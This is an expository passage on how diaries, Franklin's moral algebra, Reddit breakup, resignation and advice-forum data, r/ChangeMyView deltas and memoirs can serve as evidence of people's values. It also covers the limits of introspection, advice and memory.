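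The sentence about ten thousand pounds is the most useful. Her refusal implies that the drawbacks of Bristol outweigh £6,000 a year to her. If she means what she wrote, they don't outweigh £10,000, so the learner has both a lower and an upper limit on how much she minds them.

Her doubts are informative too. Under noisy rationality, a choice between two options of nearly equal value is weak evidence of which one a person prefers. But her long hesitation suggests that the two jobs are worth nearly the same to her, which would mean she values avoiding the drawbacks at about £6,000. This inference is shaky, because she might also hesitate if she knew little about Bristol or if the stakes frightened her. Her remark about Priya suggests that envy was part of the attraction, and she might not want an assistant to act on that.

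Most deliberation is less exact than this. In his July note on marriage, for instance, Darwin lists goods on both sides but doesn't say how much of one he would trade for another.

### Franklin's moral algebra

Benjamin Franklin described a way to make the exchange rates explicit. In 1772 the chemist Joseph Priestley asked him for advice about an important decision, apparently whether to work for Lord Shelburne. Franklin replied in a letter of 19 September that he didn't know enough to advise Priestley what to decide, but could tell him how. He thought hard decisions are hard mainly because the reasons don't all come to mind together, and while we consider some we lose sight of the others.

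His remedy was to divide a sheet of paper into two columns, for and against, and spend three or four days adding short notes of motives as they occurred to him. He then estimated their weights. If a reason on one side seemed equal to one on the other, he struck out both. If one reason in favor seemed equal to two against, he struck out all three. When he could cancel no more, he checked which column still had reasons left, waited another day or two in case he thought of anything new, and decided accordingly. He called this "Moral or Prudential Algebra".

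To see what the crossings-out add, suppose that a man considering a post with a patron writes down three reasons for (salary, time for research and new acquaintances) and two against (moving his family and depending on the patron). If he accepts, the bare choice suggests only that

salary + research + acquaintances > moving + dependence

Countless combinations of weights satisfy this. But suppose he struck out salary against moving, and research against dependence. The learner then has two equations:

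salary = moving
research = dependence

Each cancellation removes one unknown. A learner who inferred the weights from the man's behaviour would need to see many similar choices to learn as much.

Franklin conceded that nobody can measure reasons with the precision of algebraic quantities. The method also assumes that reasons add up independently. Dependence on a patron may matter a great deal if the salary can stop at any time and very little if it is guaranteed for life, so no single weight fits both cases. In 1779 Franklin recommended the method to his grandnephew Jonathan Williams, and joked that Williams would never marry unless he learned it. A spouse's good qualities seem even less likely to add up independently than the terms of a job.

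The weights may also change while the writer is thinking. Psychologists have found that people's judgments of how good and how important each attribute is tend to shift in favour of the option they are beginning to prefer. A man who is leaning towards the patron by the third day may mind moving house less than he did at first. Dated notes from early on are therefore better evidence than the finished sheet, although the finished sheet is more likely to survive.

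### Language in the months before a breakup

Few people leave anything like Franklin's sheet, but millions write, mostly under pseudonyms, on Reddit, a discussion website made up of communities called subreddits. In *Evidence of an impending breakup may exist in everyday conversation*, Seraj, Pennebaker and Blackburn (2021) used Reddit to follow 6,803 people through the end of a relationship. They found these people in the subreddit r/BreakUps and analysed over a million of their posts, or about 150 each. The posts came from every subreddit these people wrote in, including ones about sport, cooking and travel.

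The researchers couldn't observe the breakups directly, so they collected what users had written in the year before and the year after their first post in a breakup subreddit, according to The Daily Texan's *Psychology study finds language changes when approaching a breakup* (2021). They chose users who had also posted outside that subreddit, and counted the types of words they used. About three months before the breakup, people began to use "I" more and to write more informally and personally. They also used fewer articles such as "the" and "a", which the researchers treat as a sign of less analytical thinking. These changes appeared even when people were writing about something else, peaked around the breakup, and took about six months to fade.

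Seraj and colleagues conclude that language changes well before people consciously decide to end a relationship. The timing supports this only in part. SPSP's *How Long Does It Take to Get Over Someone*, which two of the researchers wrote for a society of social psychologists, dates the start of the changes to three months before people posted about the breakup. For anyone who waited a few weeks to post, the changes began less than three months before the breakup itself. People can also think about leaving for months without posting about it on Reddit, so the absence of a post doesn't show that they hadn't decided.

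UT Austin News' *Use of Pronouns May Show Signs of an Impending Breakup* (2021) reports that the early signs appeared both in people who ended the relationship and in people whose partners left them. If people who want to leave and people who want to stay both start writing "I" more often, the increase is evidence of strain but doesn't help a learner tell which of the two a person wants. The researchers found similar patterns around divorce, and weaker ones around upheavals that had nothing to do with relationships.

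The three months of changed language also don't amount to a three-month forecast, because everyone in the sample did break up. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of people in relationships will separate within three months, and that the change appears in 60 percent of them and in 20 percent of everyone else, who may be ill, bereaved or overworked. Then only about 6 percent of the people who show the change are about to separate. Similar changes do appear around other events. *Emotional and cognitive changes surrounding online depression identity claims* followed Reddit users who announced a diagnosis of depression, and reports that words to do with thinking things through became more common before the announcement and less common after it, much as they did around breakups.

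### People who quit and people who nearly did

Research on resignations has gone further in comparing people who went through the event with people who didn't. Ireland, Iserman and Adams (2023), in *Sadness and Anxiety Language in Reddit Messages Before and After Quitting*, searched Reddit for people who said they had quit their own job and used a word such as "yesterday" or "just" to show that this was recent. They paired each person with someone who wrote about as much in similar subreddits. After exclusions, 5,134 people who had quit remained. In the year before and the year after quitting, these people used more words for sadness and anxiety than the people they were paired with.

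To work out when people resigned, Ireland and colleagues' program had to filter out hypothetical messages, which it recognised from words such as "if", "should" and "might". But people write messages like "I might quit my job" while deliberating, so a researcher who wanted written deliberation could search the same histories for the messages the program filtered out.

Another problem is the comparison group. To keep out people who had quit, Ireland and colleagues excluded anyone whose messages contained even loose references to leaving a job. This also removed people who had thought hard about quitting and stayed. Those people are the right comparison for learning what someone values from her resignation, because they faced the same decision and chose differently. Without them, the extra sadness could come from having a bad job, whether or not one decides to leave it.

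*Linguistic Analysis of Online Domestic Violence Testimonies in the Context of COVID-19* compares posts by people who left abusive relationships with posts by people who stayed. It reports that those who had left used more insight words and more analytical language, while those who had stayed used more negations. But people may gain insight after leaving, when they try to make sense of what happened, so this isn't evidence that insight led them to leave. People also stay with violent partners because they are afraid or have nowhere else to live, so a learner would be badly wrong to treat staying as a preference.

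### Changes of mind on r/ChangeMyView

All these studies count words and do little to analyze arguments. Arguments about political opinions are on record in the subreddit r/ChangeMyView. A user posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning, and others try to change the user's mind. If someone succeeds, the user replies with the Greek letter delta and explains how and why the opinion changed. For *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected over 20,000 of these discussions from January 2013 to August 2015.

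The forum suits research because several people argue against the same opinion and the same stated reasons for it, and the poster marks which attempt worked. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to enter were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. The advantage of entering early also held for newcomers to the forum. Some back-and-forth between challenger and poster was associated with success, but after about five replies in one exchange, the challenger had almost no chance of earning a delta.

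They also tried to predict which of two similar counterarguments had won, where guessing would be right half the time. A program that looked only at which words each argument contained got 59.6 percent right. One that compared the argument's wording with the original post's got 65.1 percent. The best single clue was how much the challenger's vocabulary differed from the poster's. Perhaps people are more likely to change their minds when someone raises a consideration they hadn't mentioned, although Tan and colleagues don't claim any of their findings are causal.

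Later work has looked more closely at the poster's own reasoning. *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018) starts from the idea in argumentation theory that a persuasive argument builds on premises the hearer already accepts, so it models a challenger's argument together with the reasoning it attacks. *Changing Views* (2019) points out that researchers can't directly infer which chain of arguments persuaded someone unless that person says so. This makes the deltas valuable, but research that uses them depends on posters knowing what changed their minds. The evidence is also ageing. The forum had over 3 million users by March 2023, yet *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) still analysed discussions from 2013 to 2015 that Tan and colleagues had released.

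It is much harder to tell in advance who will change their mind. When Tan and colleagues tried to predict this from the original post alone, their program scored an AUC of 0.54. This means that, given one post whose author later gave a delta and one whose author didn't, the program would rate the first as more open to persuasion 54 percent of the time. In a pilot test, human readers did no better than chance. So even a long statement of someone's reasons reveals little about how firmly they hold the opinion.

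### What a change of mind shows about values

A person can change an opinion without changing any values. One poster whom Tan and colleagues quote thought people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. A challenger replied that mixing fast and slow cars would cause many accidents. Suppose the poster had expected a thousand extra crashes a year without speed limits, now expects four thousand, and gives up his opinion. He has changed only his estimate of the crashes, and still cares about freedom and safety as much as before.

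His change of mind still reveals something about his values. Let F be the value he places on the freedom and C the harm he sees in a thousand crashes. He supported abolition when he expected a thousand crashes, so F is greater than C. He opposed it when he expected four thousand, so F is less than 4C. A poster who never changed his mind would have given only one of these limits. Like the nurse's remark about ten thousand pounds, a change of mind gives a range in which the exchange rate must lie.

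This works only if the weights did not change. Perhaps he had already expected four thousand crashes, and changed his mind when someone described a child's death so vividly that C rose. Or he may not have thought about crashes until a challenger mentioned them, which added a feature to his list. The delta is the same in each case. His explanation may show which happened, and a learner that ignores it could mistake a new fact for a new value.

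Resignations from a political party are ambiguous in the same way. One member might leave because the party dropped its promise to build council housing, and another because he has become a landlord and no longer wants the housing built. A membership list records only that both resigned. If both wrote down their reasons beforehand, a learner could predict that the first would return if the party restored its promise and the second wouldn't.

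Giving a delta also takes almost no effort, and the forum's customs encourage it. Someone who concedes an argument about speed limits may keep driving at ninety, so a delta is better evidence of the values people state than of those they act on.

### Whether people know their own reasons

The most serious objection to all this evidence is that people may not know why they make their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. People can fluently explain why they took a job, but Nisbett and Wilson think people often infer the explanation from a general theory of why anyone would take such a job.

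In their best-known experiment, the researchers asked passers-by to compare four identical pairs of stockings. According to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position.

Much of the other evidence comes from other psychologists' experiments. In one by Zimbardo and colleagues, people took a series of painful electric shocks while learning something, then agreed to do it again. Those given only a weak reason for continuing learned faster and reacted less physically to the shocks than those given a good one. The usual explanation is that they justified their choice to themselves by deciding that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they didn't report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed the studies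 that measured both behaviour and verbal reports, and in most of them they found no significant effect on the reports.

They argued that people's reports are accurate when the real influence is noticeable and is a plausible cause of the choice. Salary and a mother who hates being alone meet both conditions, while the position of a pair of stockings meets neither. This is some reason to trust what people say about big decisions. But if people name salary because everyone knows that salary matters, they will name it whether or not it mattered to them. The ratio of the two probabilities is then close to one, so naming salary is nearly worthless as evidence. By the same logic, a reason that few people would think to give is stronger evidence.

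One experiment in their review supports using diaries. Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions, which shifted the opinions of those who believed they had a free choice about writing them. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these people misremembered their old opinions as the same as their new ones. A diary entry from the week before would have recorded the original opinions, which is a strong reason to prefer text written before a decision to an account written after it.

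Critics objected early on that Nisbett and Wilson never clearly defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of one of their experiments found evidence that people did have some access to them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment rest on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to be about. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) noted that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no empirical research programme was continuing its work.

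The stocking experiment is also weaker evidence about what people value than about what causes their choices. Position affected which pair people picked, but presumably nobody wants stockings because they were on the right. A shopper who mistakenly said she chose a pair for its soft fabric may still have been right that she likes soft fabrics.

Researchers can test people's accounts more directly when there are many choices to compare them with. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make a series of choices and then report how they had made them. The researchers used a computational model to infer from the choices which process each person had used, then scored the reports against the result. This test suits choices between films or flats, but people make decisions such as whom to marry too rarely for it to work.

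### When writing down reasons changes the attitude

In 1984, Timothy Wilson, who co-wrote the 1977 article, and his colleagues published an experiment in which people who were dating rated how well their relationship was going. Some of them first wrote down why it was going the way it was. Months later, the researchers checked which couples were still together. The ratings of people who hadn't written down reasons predicted this much better than the ratings of those who had.

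Wilson's explanation is that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words, such as a shared taste in films, leave out those that are harder to express, and then adjust their attitude to fit the list. If so, Franklin's sheet is an imperfect record of its author's weights, and writing it may also change those weights, at least for a while.

The experiment doesn't show that analysing reasons leads to worse decisions. A relationship can last because neither partner can afford to move out, or end when only one of them wants to leave, so its survival is a poor measure of what either of them valued. People in the experiment also wrote their reasons on request in a single session, whereas Franklin allowed several days for less obvious motives to come to mind. But more time may not help. In a 1993 follow-up, Wilson and Dolores Kraft had people analyse their relationships repeatedly over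 several weeks, and found that the participants' attitudes moved towards the reasons they had listed.

A learner that reads a diary should therefore treat feelings and reasons as different kinds of evidence. If a woman writes that she was glad to hear her boyfriend's key in the door, that may be a better predictor of whether they stay together than a careful list of his merits. The list is still useful if they separate, because it gives some idea of what she would look for in someone else.

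## Advice columns and forum verdicts

People who can't make a decision alone sometimes write to a stranger about it. The reply adds a second person's reasoning, and on a forum hundreds of others may reply too. This gives a learner far more text about each decision, but that text mixes the values of several people, only one of whom has to live with the result.

### What one exchange records

Consider an invented post on an advice forum:

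"My sister wants to borrow £4,000 for her wedding. I have £6,000 saved towards a flat. She paid my rent for three months when I lost my job, but she's hopeless with money. Would I be wrong to say no?"

The most popular reply is "Keep your savings. You needed that rent, and nobody needs a wedding." Thirty people agree that she may refuse, and ten say she owes her sister the loan.

The post gives only the asker's side. Her sister might say that she asked for half as much, or that she had always repaid her debts. But a reader can also learn from which facts the asker chose to include. The rent counts against her, so someone who only wanted permission to refuse would probably have left it out. Mentioning it suggests that she cares about returning favours. Her remark about her sister's spending is weaker evidence, because it helps her case whatever she values. The way a conflict is told can also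 affect the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports that language models changed 24 percent of their verdicts when the same conflict was retold from a different point of view.

She asks whether refusing would be wrong. She could have asked whether she would regret it, or how to refuse without a quarrel, and each question would suggest a different worry.

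The reply's recommendation and two reasons suggest that the adviser ranks need above celebration and doesn't think three months' rent creates a debt of £4,000. If he had told her to lend £1,000, the reply would have revealed more about how large a debt he thinks the rent does create.

Forum votes show what people would tolerate in others, but we would have to see their own choices to learn which of the tolerable options they prefer. For example, a voter can think that the asker is entitled to refuse a sibling a loan and still lend money to his own sister.

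Newspaper advice columns have the same parts except for the votes. The columnist also picks which letters to print and writes for thousands of readers besides the asker, so an answer may be wittier or more conventional than a private one would be. But a columnist who answers letters for decades makes far more recommendations than anyone has marriages or careers. A learner could estimate the weights behind those recommendations much as Huang and colleagues estimated a driver's. However, these would be the weights the columnist applies to other people's lives, and columns and forums usually don't record what the asker did next.

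### Rules of thumb from headlines

In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) tried to write down the unspoken rules behind everyday judgments. They collected 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 12,000 were headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby, and 30,000 were titles from r/AmItheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The rest came from a confessions subreddit and a collection of short stories about everyday life. Paid workers then wrote between one and five rules of thumb for each situation, as if teaching a five-year-old how to behave. This produced 292,000 rules, averaging ten words each.

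One rule for a title about withdrawing a friend's wedding invitation is that people who pay for a celebration may invite whomever they like. Another is that taking back an invitation is tacky.

Workers also labelled the rules on twelve dimensions, such as whether the action is legal and how much social pressure people feel about it. They had to record the judgment the rule expressed even if they disagreed with it. They could signal disagreement by estimating what share of people would accept the rule, from almost no one to over 90 percent. These figures are therefore the workers' guesses about public opinion. To see how such labels vary, Forbes and colleagues had fifty workers label each of 400 rules. Women expected more agreement than men did, and city-dwellers expected more than people in rural areas did.

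Forbes and colleagues took topics from the people who wrote to Dear Abby and the forum, but did not use Abby's answers or the forum's verdicts. The rules express the values of the 137 workers who wrote them, nearly all of whom had lived in the United States for at least ten years. A worker might see only the headline "Gentle Nudge Has Not Worked to Dislodge Mom From House", without knowing whether the mother was ill or had anywhere else to go.

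The rules also lack weights. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", they include that injuring people is unacceptable and that people shouldn't steal, but not how far the theft excuses the punch. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many situations had few rules, and that in most of these all the rules supported the same verdict. The researchers added opposing rules by replacing judgment words with their opposites. This gives a program both sides to choose from, but the added rules aren't evidence that anyone holds the opposite view.

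### Counting verdicts

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) used verdicts from the forum r/AmItheAsshole. Commenters there give one of five verdicts, usually as an abbreviation: the poster is wrong, the other person is wrong, everyone is wrong, no one is wrong, or more information is needed. The dataset contains 32,766 posts from November 2018 to April 2019, with 626,714 verdicts. Most posts concern something the poster has already done, but some posters ask whether they would be in the wrong if they did something, and these posts are written deliberation of the kind found in diaries.

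A program extracted the verdicts by searching for their abbreviations. Compared with labels the researchers had assigned by hand, its output scored 0.92 on average, where 1 is perfect. Because posters sometimes edit their stories after reading the comments, the researchers recovered the original text from a copy that an automated account posts under each story. In a sample of 2,500 posts, 54 percent of verdicts blamed the other person and 30 percent blamed the poster.

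Half of the posts had eight verdicts or fewer, which is too few to show what the community thinks about a close case. If 60 percent of the forum's members would excuse a poster and 40 percent would blame her, a majority of eight members chosen at random would excuse her only 59 percent of the time. The eight would split evenly 23 percent of the time, and a majority would blame her 17 percent of the time.

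Lourie and colleagues made a similar calculation for the whole collection. They imagined a forecaster who knew exactly how the community would divide on every post, but not which members would comment. This forecaster would score about 0.71 out of 1 at naming the most common verdict. Human judges scored 0.49, so people find it hard to guess what a group of strangers will decide.

People did much better on simpler questions. The researchers paired short descriptions of actions from the posts and asked five paid workers which action in each pair was less ethical. All five thought it was less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Human judges scored 0.80 on these pairs, against an estimated ceiling of 0.85. Part of the improvement comes from having two possible answers instead of five. The researchers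 screened the workers partly by how well they agreed with one another, so these scores may overstate agreement among people in general.

### Choosing the best advice

For *TuringAdvice*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) collected 616,000 pieces of advice on 188,000 situations from ten subreddits, on subjects such as dating, marriage, law and computer trouble. Reddit users can vote each reply up or down, and the researchers treated the top-scoring reply as the forum's best advice, though they noted that other factors also affect the score.

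One of their tests measured how often outsiders agree with the forum's ranking. For 200 recent situations, three paid workers compared the top reply with the runner-up and said which was more helpful, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they sided with the forum 59 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. This makes a narrow lead in votes weak evidence about values, though it doesn't show that the votes are arbitrary, since two highly rated replies may both be good.

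Zellers and colleagues also report agreement between workers of 0.60 to 0.69, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. This is fairly high, but the workers were diagnosing what was wrong with machine-written advice, and they could agree that a reply made no sense without agreeing about what matters in life.

Much good advice reveals little about the adviser's values. In one example, a student who panics at the sight of dead animals has to do a dissection, and her teacher won't give her another assignment. The adviser takes her goal as given and suggests that she email someone more senior, ideally a counsellor.

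This suggests a simple model of how an adviser rates a possible recommendation:

score = λ × (value by the adviser's own standards) + (1 − λ) × (value by what the adviser thinks the asker's standards are)

The recommendation reveals only what the adviser believes the asker wants if λ is 0, and what he would want in her position if λ is 1. Advice about a broken laptop presumably has a λ near 0. The reply about the wedding loan seems to have a higher one, since the adviser dismisses weddings without asking what this one means to her. If a learner's model fixes λ at 1 for all advice, it will treat advisers' guesses about what askers want as the advisers' own values.

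### What people ask about and what others blame

Most of these conflicts set one good against another. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues sorted about 100,000 r/AmItheAsshole discussions into 47 topics and found that most combined at least two, such as family and money (*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, 2022). These combinations could reveal how people trade one good off against another, but the verdicts didn't follow in any simple way from the moral concerns in the stories. Unlike the value of a flight in Lin and colleagues' game, blame doesn't seem to be a simple sum of separate features.

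*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the forum, covering 369,161 posts and 11 million comments. The researchers developed a list of 29 types of dilemma, had people label 5,090 posts, and trained a program to label the rest. A post could belong to several types. Overall, when a post's author had done the act in question, an average of 31 percent of verdicts put at least some blame on the author.

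| Type of dilemma | Share of posts | Average share of verdicts blaming the author |
|---|---|---|
| Doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| Not doing something that the other person wants or expects | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Harming or offending someone by accident | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| Having a feeling that may be wrong and that others don't know about | 12.7% | 28.1% |
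| Passing judgment on someone | 8.7% | 42.7% |

Askers often worried about not doing what someone close to them expected, yet voters blamed them less for this than for any other type of dilemma. Yudkin and colleagues suggest that people may worry more than they need to about refusing requests. But a woman who refuses to visit her mother probably cares more about what her mother will think than what strangers will. She may also value her mother's wishes more than the voters do. If so, her worry is evidence of her values, and a learner that used the verdict to correct her would replace those values with the forum's.

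The most blamed types were cheating, at 45 percent, and deliberate dishonesty, at 43 percent, compared with 39 percent for harming someone on purpose. People seldom ask a forum whether a serious assault was wrong, so these figures don't show that voters mind a lie more than an injury. Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that the worst harms are probably missing from the posts and that they couldn't compare lies and harms of equal severity.

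Relationships affect which dilemmas arise. Compared with posts about mothers, posts about boyfriends more often involved cheating or the poster expecting something of him, and less often involved the poster failing to do what was expected. Across all relationships, failing to meet expectations came up more with people close to the poster. Breaking rules in public and not following a fair procedure, for example by jumping a queue, came up more with distant people. Yudkin and colleagues report blame by type of dilemma, not by relationship, so their results link verdicts to relationships only indirectly, because close relationships produce more of the failures that voters readily excuse.

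To test whether the forum is typical, researchers asked 510 people, chosen to match the US population, about a time they had worried that they were in the wrong, and had other participants judge the stories. Types of conduct that were common on the forum also tended to be common in these stories (a correlation of 0.73), and types that drew more blame on the forum tended to seem more wrong to the new judges (0.68). This is good evidence that the forum reflects wider opinion about kinds of conduct. It doesn't show that the forum would agree with other people about a particular case, because averaging over thousands of posts removes details that could change the verdict.

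Two people can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected posts from the second half of 2024, identified the values that commenters appealed to, and grouped them into sixty. Autonomy was the most common, at only 5.5 percent of mentions, and the top ten together made up 35 percent. Someone who excuses the asker in the wedding example because adults may do as they like with their money would probably also excuse her for spending it on a holiday, but someone who excuses her because she needs a home might not. The sixty values are only a rough guide, since language models extracted the values and first named the groups, which five people then revised.

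A newer study, *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026), uses 126,716 verdicts from 18,111 commenters, or about seven each, with the age and gender of both commenter and poster. Suppose a learner is comparing two descriptions of a commenter, and each verdict favours one of them by 2.7 to 1, as a single overtaking did in the driving example. If five of his seven verdicts favour the first description and two favour the second, the odds are about 20 to 1 for the first. But these verdicts are evidence of how he judges other people, which may differ from how he decides for himself.

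### Verdicts that influence other verdicts

Forty verdicts count as forty pieces of evidence only if the voters decided separately, and on a forum they can read one another's comments first. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the post, partly to make the verdicts more independent, but those commenters could still have read the other comments.

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested how much a forum's verdict affects people's own judgments. They gave 2,159 people two dilemmas each from r/AmItheAsshole and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating. Some participants then saw what share of the forum had agreed with them, without any of the arguments, while a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then answered again. An answer counted as weakened if the person changed the verdict or became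 less confident. This happened with 5.3 percent of answers in the control group and 15.9 percent among people who saw the forum's split. Among the latter, the figure was 27.3 percent for those who learned they were in the minority and 7.9 percent for those in the majority.

Among participants who weren't already at maximum confidence, 25.9 percent became more confident after seeing the split, compared with 8.6 percent in the control group. So a lopsided vote on a forum may partly reflect the first few comments. Upvotes are probably affected more. Chen and colleagues counted comments instead because upvotes tend to go to the verdict that is already winning.

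The size of the effect on a real forum is uncertain. Participants saw exact percentages, which are harder to ignore than a page of comments. But they had already committed to an answer, and someone who reads the comments before forming an opinion may be easier to sway.

### Whether advisers would take their own advice

Social Chemistry 101, Scruples and TuringAdvice don't record what the people who gave judgments or advice did when they faced the same decision. In a 1999 paper, the psychologists Laura Kray and Richard Gonzalez compared advising and choosing more directly. They reported that advisers gave more weight to the attribute of an option that seemed most important, while people choosing for themselves spread the weight more evenly across attributes.

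Advice could mislead a learner about the adviser's own priorities. Suppose one job scores 8 for interest and 4 for pay, and another scores 5 for interest and 8 for pay. A man gives interest a weight of 0.55 and pay a weight of 0.45 when he chooses for himself, but 0.7 and 0.3 when he advises a friend. He would recommend the first job to his friend but take the second himself, so a learner that inferred his priorities from his advice would predict his choice wrongly.

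| | Interesting job | Well-paid job |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing for himself | 0.55 × 8 + 0.45 × 4 = 6.20 | 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 8 = 6.35 |
| Advising a friend | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.80 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.90 |

He takes the well-paid job himself but tells his friend to take the interesting one, and he is honest both times. A learner given only his advice would correctly infer that he cares more about interest than pay. But it would infer that interest matters 2.3 times as much to him, when the ratio in his own choice is 1.2, and so would wrongly predict that he takes the interesting job. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, advice is better evidence of how people rank their values than of how much of one they would trade for another.

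The difference between what people advise and what they choose for themselves varies by situation. In 2020, Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu reviewed experiments on risky decisions and found that people took slightly more risk, on average, when deciding for others than for themselves. Deciding for someone is also different from advising them, because an adviser can leave the final choice, and some of the responsibility, to the other person.

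Advice is arguably better evidence than behavior because the adviser isn't tempted. Bob, the smoker who may be in denial, would probably tell his nephew not to start. Alice, who put off her paper, would probably tell a friend to begin early. If cravings and procrastination distort what people do, their advice may be closer to what they would want for themselves on reflection. Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross reported experiments in 2014 that support this. People reasoned more wisely about a friend's relationship problem than about the same problem in their own lives. They were more likely to admit the limits of their knowledge, consider other people's points of view and look for a compromise. The difference disappeared when the researchers asked participants to think about their own problem as an outsider would. This suggests that people can reason well about their own lives, but that being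 in the middle of a problem makes this harder.

However, Grossmann and Kross measured how people reasoned, and someone can weigh every point of view and still not know what he wants. Distance also removes the consequences of a choice along with its temptations. A stranger who tells a woman to leave her husband won't have to find a flat, share custody of the children or spend Christmas alone. He may leave these hardships out because he doesn't feel them, or because she didn't mention them. Giving advice can also be an easy way to look principled. A man who tells others to report a dishonest boss, but has kept quiet about his own, may value honesty less than he appears to.

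His silence doesn't settle the question either, since he may value honesty but lack courage. Advice is probably the better guide where people often regret giving in to an impulse, as with smoking, and the worse guide where the main obstacle to following it is a real loss that only the asker would suffer.

A more direct test could use Reddit histories to find people who had told strangers to quit a bad job and later wrote about whether to quit their own. If they stayed and called it cowardice, their earlier advice was probably close to what they valued. If they stayed and wrote about a mortgage or a sick child, they had probably left such concerns out of their advice because they wouldn't have to live with the consequences.

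## Memoirs and autobiographies

Advisers seldom tell the asker what they did in a similar position, but memoirists describe decades of situations, how they acted, why, and how things turned out. Steinhardt and Evans noted that learning algorithms need pairs of situations and actions, and memoir comes closer to providing these than most other writing. Unlike most records of behaviour, it also follows careers and marriages long enough to include their results. Memoir therefore seems to be the best written substitute for demonstrations, although memoirists often write decades after the events, and they write for readers.

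### One passage as a sequence of decisions

Darwin wrote his autobiography in 1876, aged 67, partly to interest his children and grandchildren. In one passage he explains how, at 22, he came to join HMS Beagle, the survey ship on which he spent five years as a naturalist. A researcher could code it like this:

| Situation | Action | Result | Reason Darwin gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Cambridge professor writes to him about an unpaid place on the ship. His father objects, but will consent if any man of common sense advises him to go. | He refuses the place that evening. | He seems to have lost it. | His father's objection, although he was eager to go |
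| He is out shooting at his uncle's estate when his uncle offers to drive him home and talk to his father. | He goes with his uncle. | His father consents. | His father thought the uncle one of the most sensible men in the world |
| The captain has yet to accept him, and dislikes the shape of his nose. | He goes to meet the captain. | He sails, and the voyage determines his career. | None |

A learner that assumes noisy rationality can infer preferences from these rows much as it does from lane changes. The first row suggests that his father's wishes mattered more to him than the voyage, and the last suggests that the voyage mattered more to him than staying at home.

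The passage doesn't describe what he would have done at home, though his family expected him to become a clergyman. It also doesn't show how dangerous he thought the voyage was or what he would have given up for it.

Letters from 1831 fill some of these gaps and correct the autobiography's impression that the uncle's help came by luck. Darwin remarks there that few uncles would have offered it. But on 31 August, the day before the drive, he wrote to his father from his uncle's house and asked him to reconsider, enclosing a list of his father's eight objections with his uncle's answer to each. A learner that had only the autobiography would miss this appeal, which is the best evidence of how much Darwin wanted to go.

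In the same letter he promised never to mention the subject again if his father said no. The promise puts an upper limit on the value of the voyage to him, much as the nurse's remark about £10,000 did for the drawbacks of Bristol. The limit is uncertain, because he would need his father's money on the voyage and promising to obey was a good way to persuade him.

### What authors remember

People remember more events from adolescence and early adulthood than from other periods, a pattern that PsyBlog's *Commitment and Self-Consistency Bias In Psychology* calls the reminiscence bump. This helps researchers who use memoirs to study what people value, since many people choose a career or a spouse in those years. One explanation, from Rathbone and colleagues (2008), is that when people form a new image of themselves, the memories connected with it stay easy to recall later in life. A doctor would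 then remember applying to medical school, but might forget the job in a bank that she nearly took, because she never became a banker. Memoirs will therefore often leave out the options people rejected, which records of behaviour don't show either.

People also remember their successes more accurately than their failures. According to Lane Community College's *Memory Distortions* (2024), students recalled their good high school grades with 89 percent accuracy and their bad ones with 29 percent. When they misremembered a low grade, they tended to remember it as higher.

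The episodes people consider important also change. The psychologist Dan McAdams and his colleagues asked students to describe the key scenes of their lives, then asked again three months and three years later. Most of the scenes the students chose at first didn't come up again. A memoir written in another year might therefore contain a different set of decisions, even if every memory in it were accurate.

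### How memory changes to fit the present

Researchers can measure errors of memory by asking people a question and later asking them to recall their answers. The political scientist Greg Markus studied 898 parents and 1,135 of their children, who gave their opinions in 1973 and again in 1982 on issues such as gender equality and the legalisation of marijuana. According to PsyBlog, only about a third correctly recalled their 1973 answers in 1982, and another third were wrong by three or more points on a seven-point scale. Most of the errors moved the old opinion closer to the current one. People with strong feelings about an issue remembered better, so memories of major decisions may be more reliable.

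Memories of personal matters can be less accurate over longer periods. In a study that Daniel Offer and colleagues published in 2000, 67 men aged 48 tried to recall how they had answered questions at 14 about their families, religion and other parts of their lives. Overall, they did no better than chance.

People also tend to remember their past feelings as closer to their present ones than they were. In *The Seven Sins of Memory* (2002), the psychologist Daniel Schacter describes research in which couples rated their relationships and, eight months later, tried to remember their ratings. Among those whose feelings hadn't changed, 89 percent of women and 85 percent of men remembered correctly, compared with only 22 percent of women and 15 percent of men among those whose feelings had changed. Over four years, the figures were about 80 percent for people whose feelings hadn't changed and 20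 percent for those whose feelings had.

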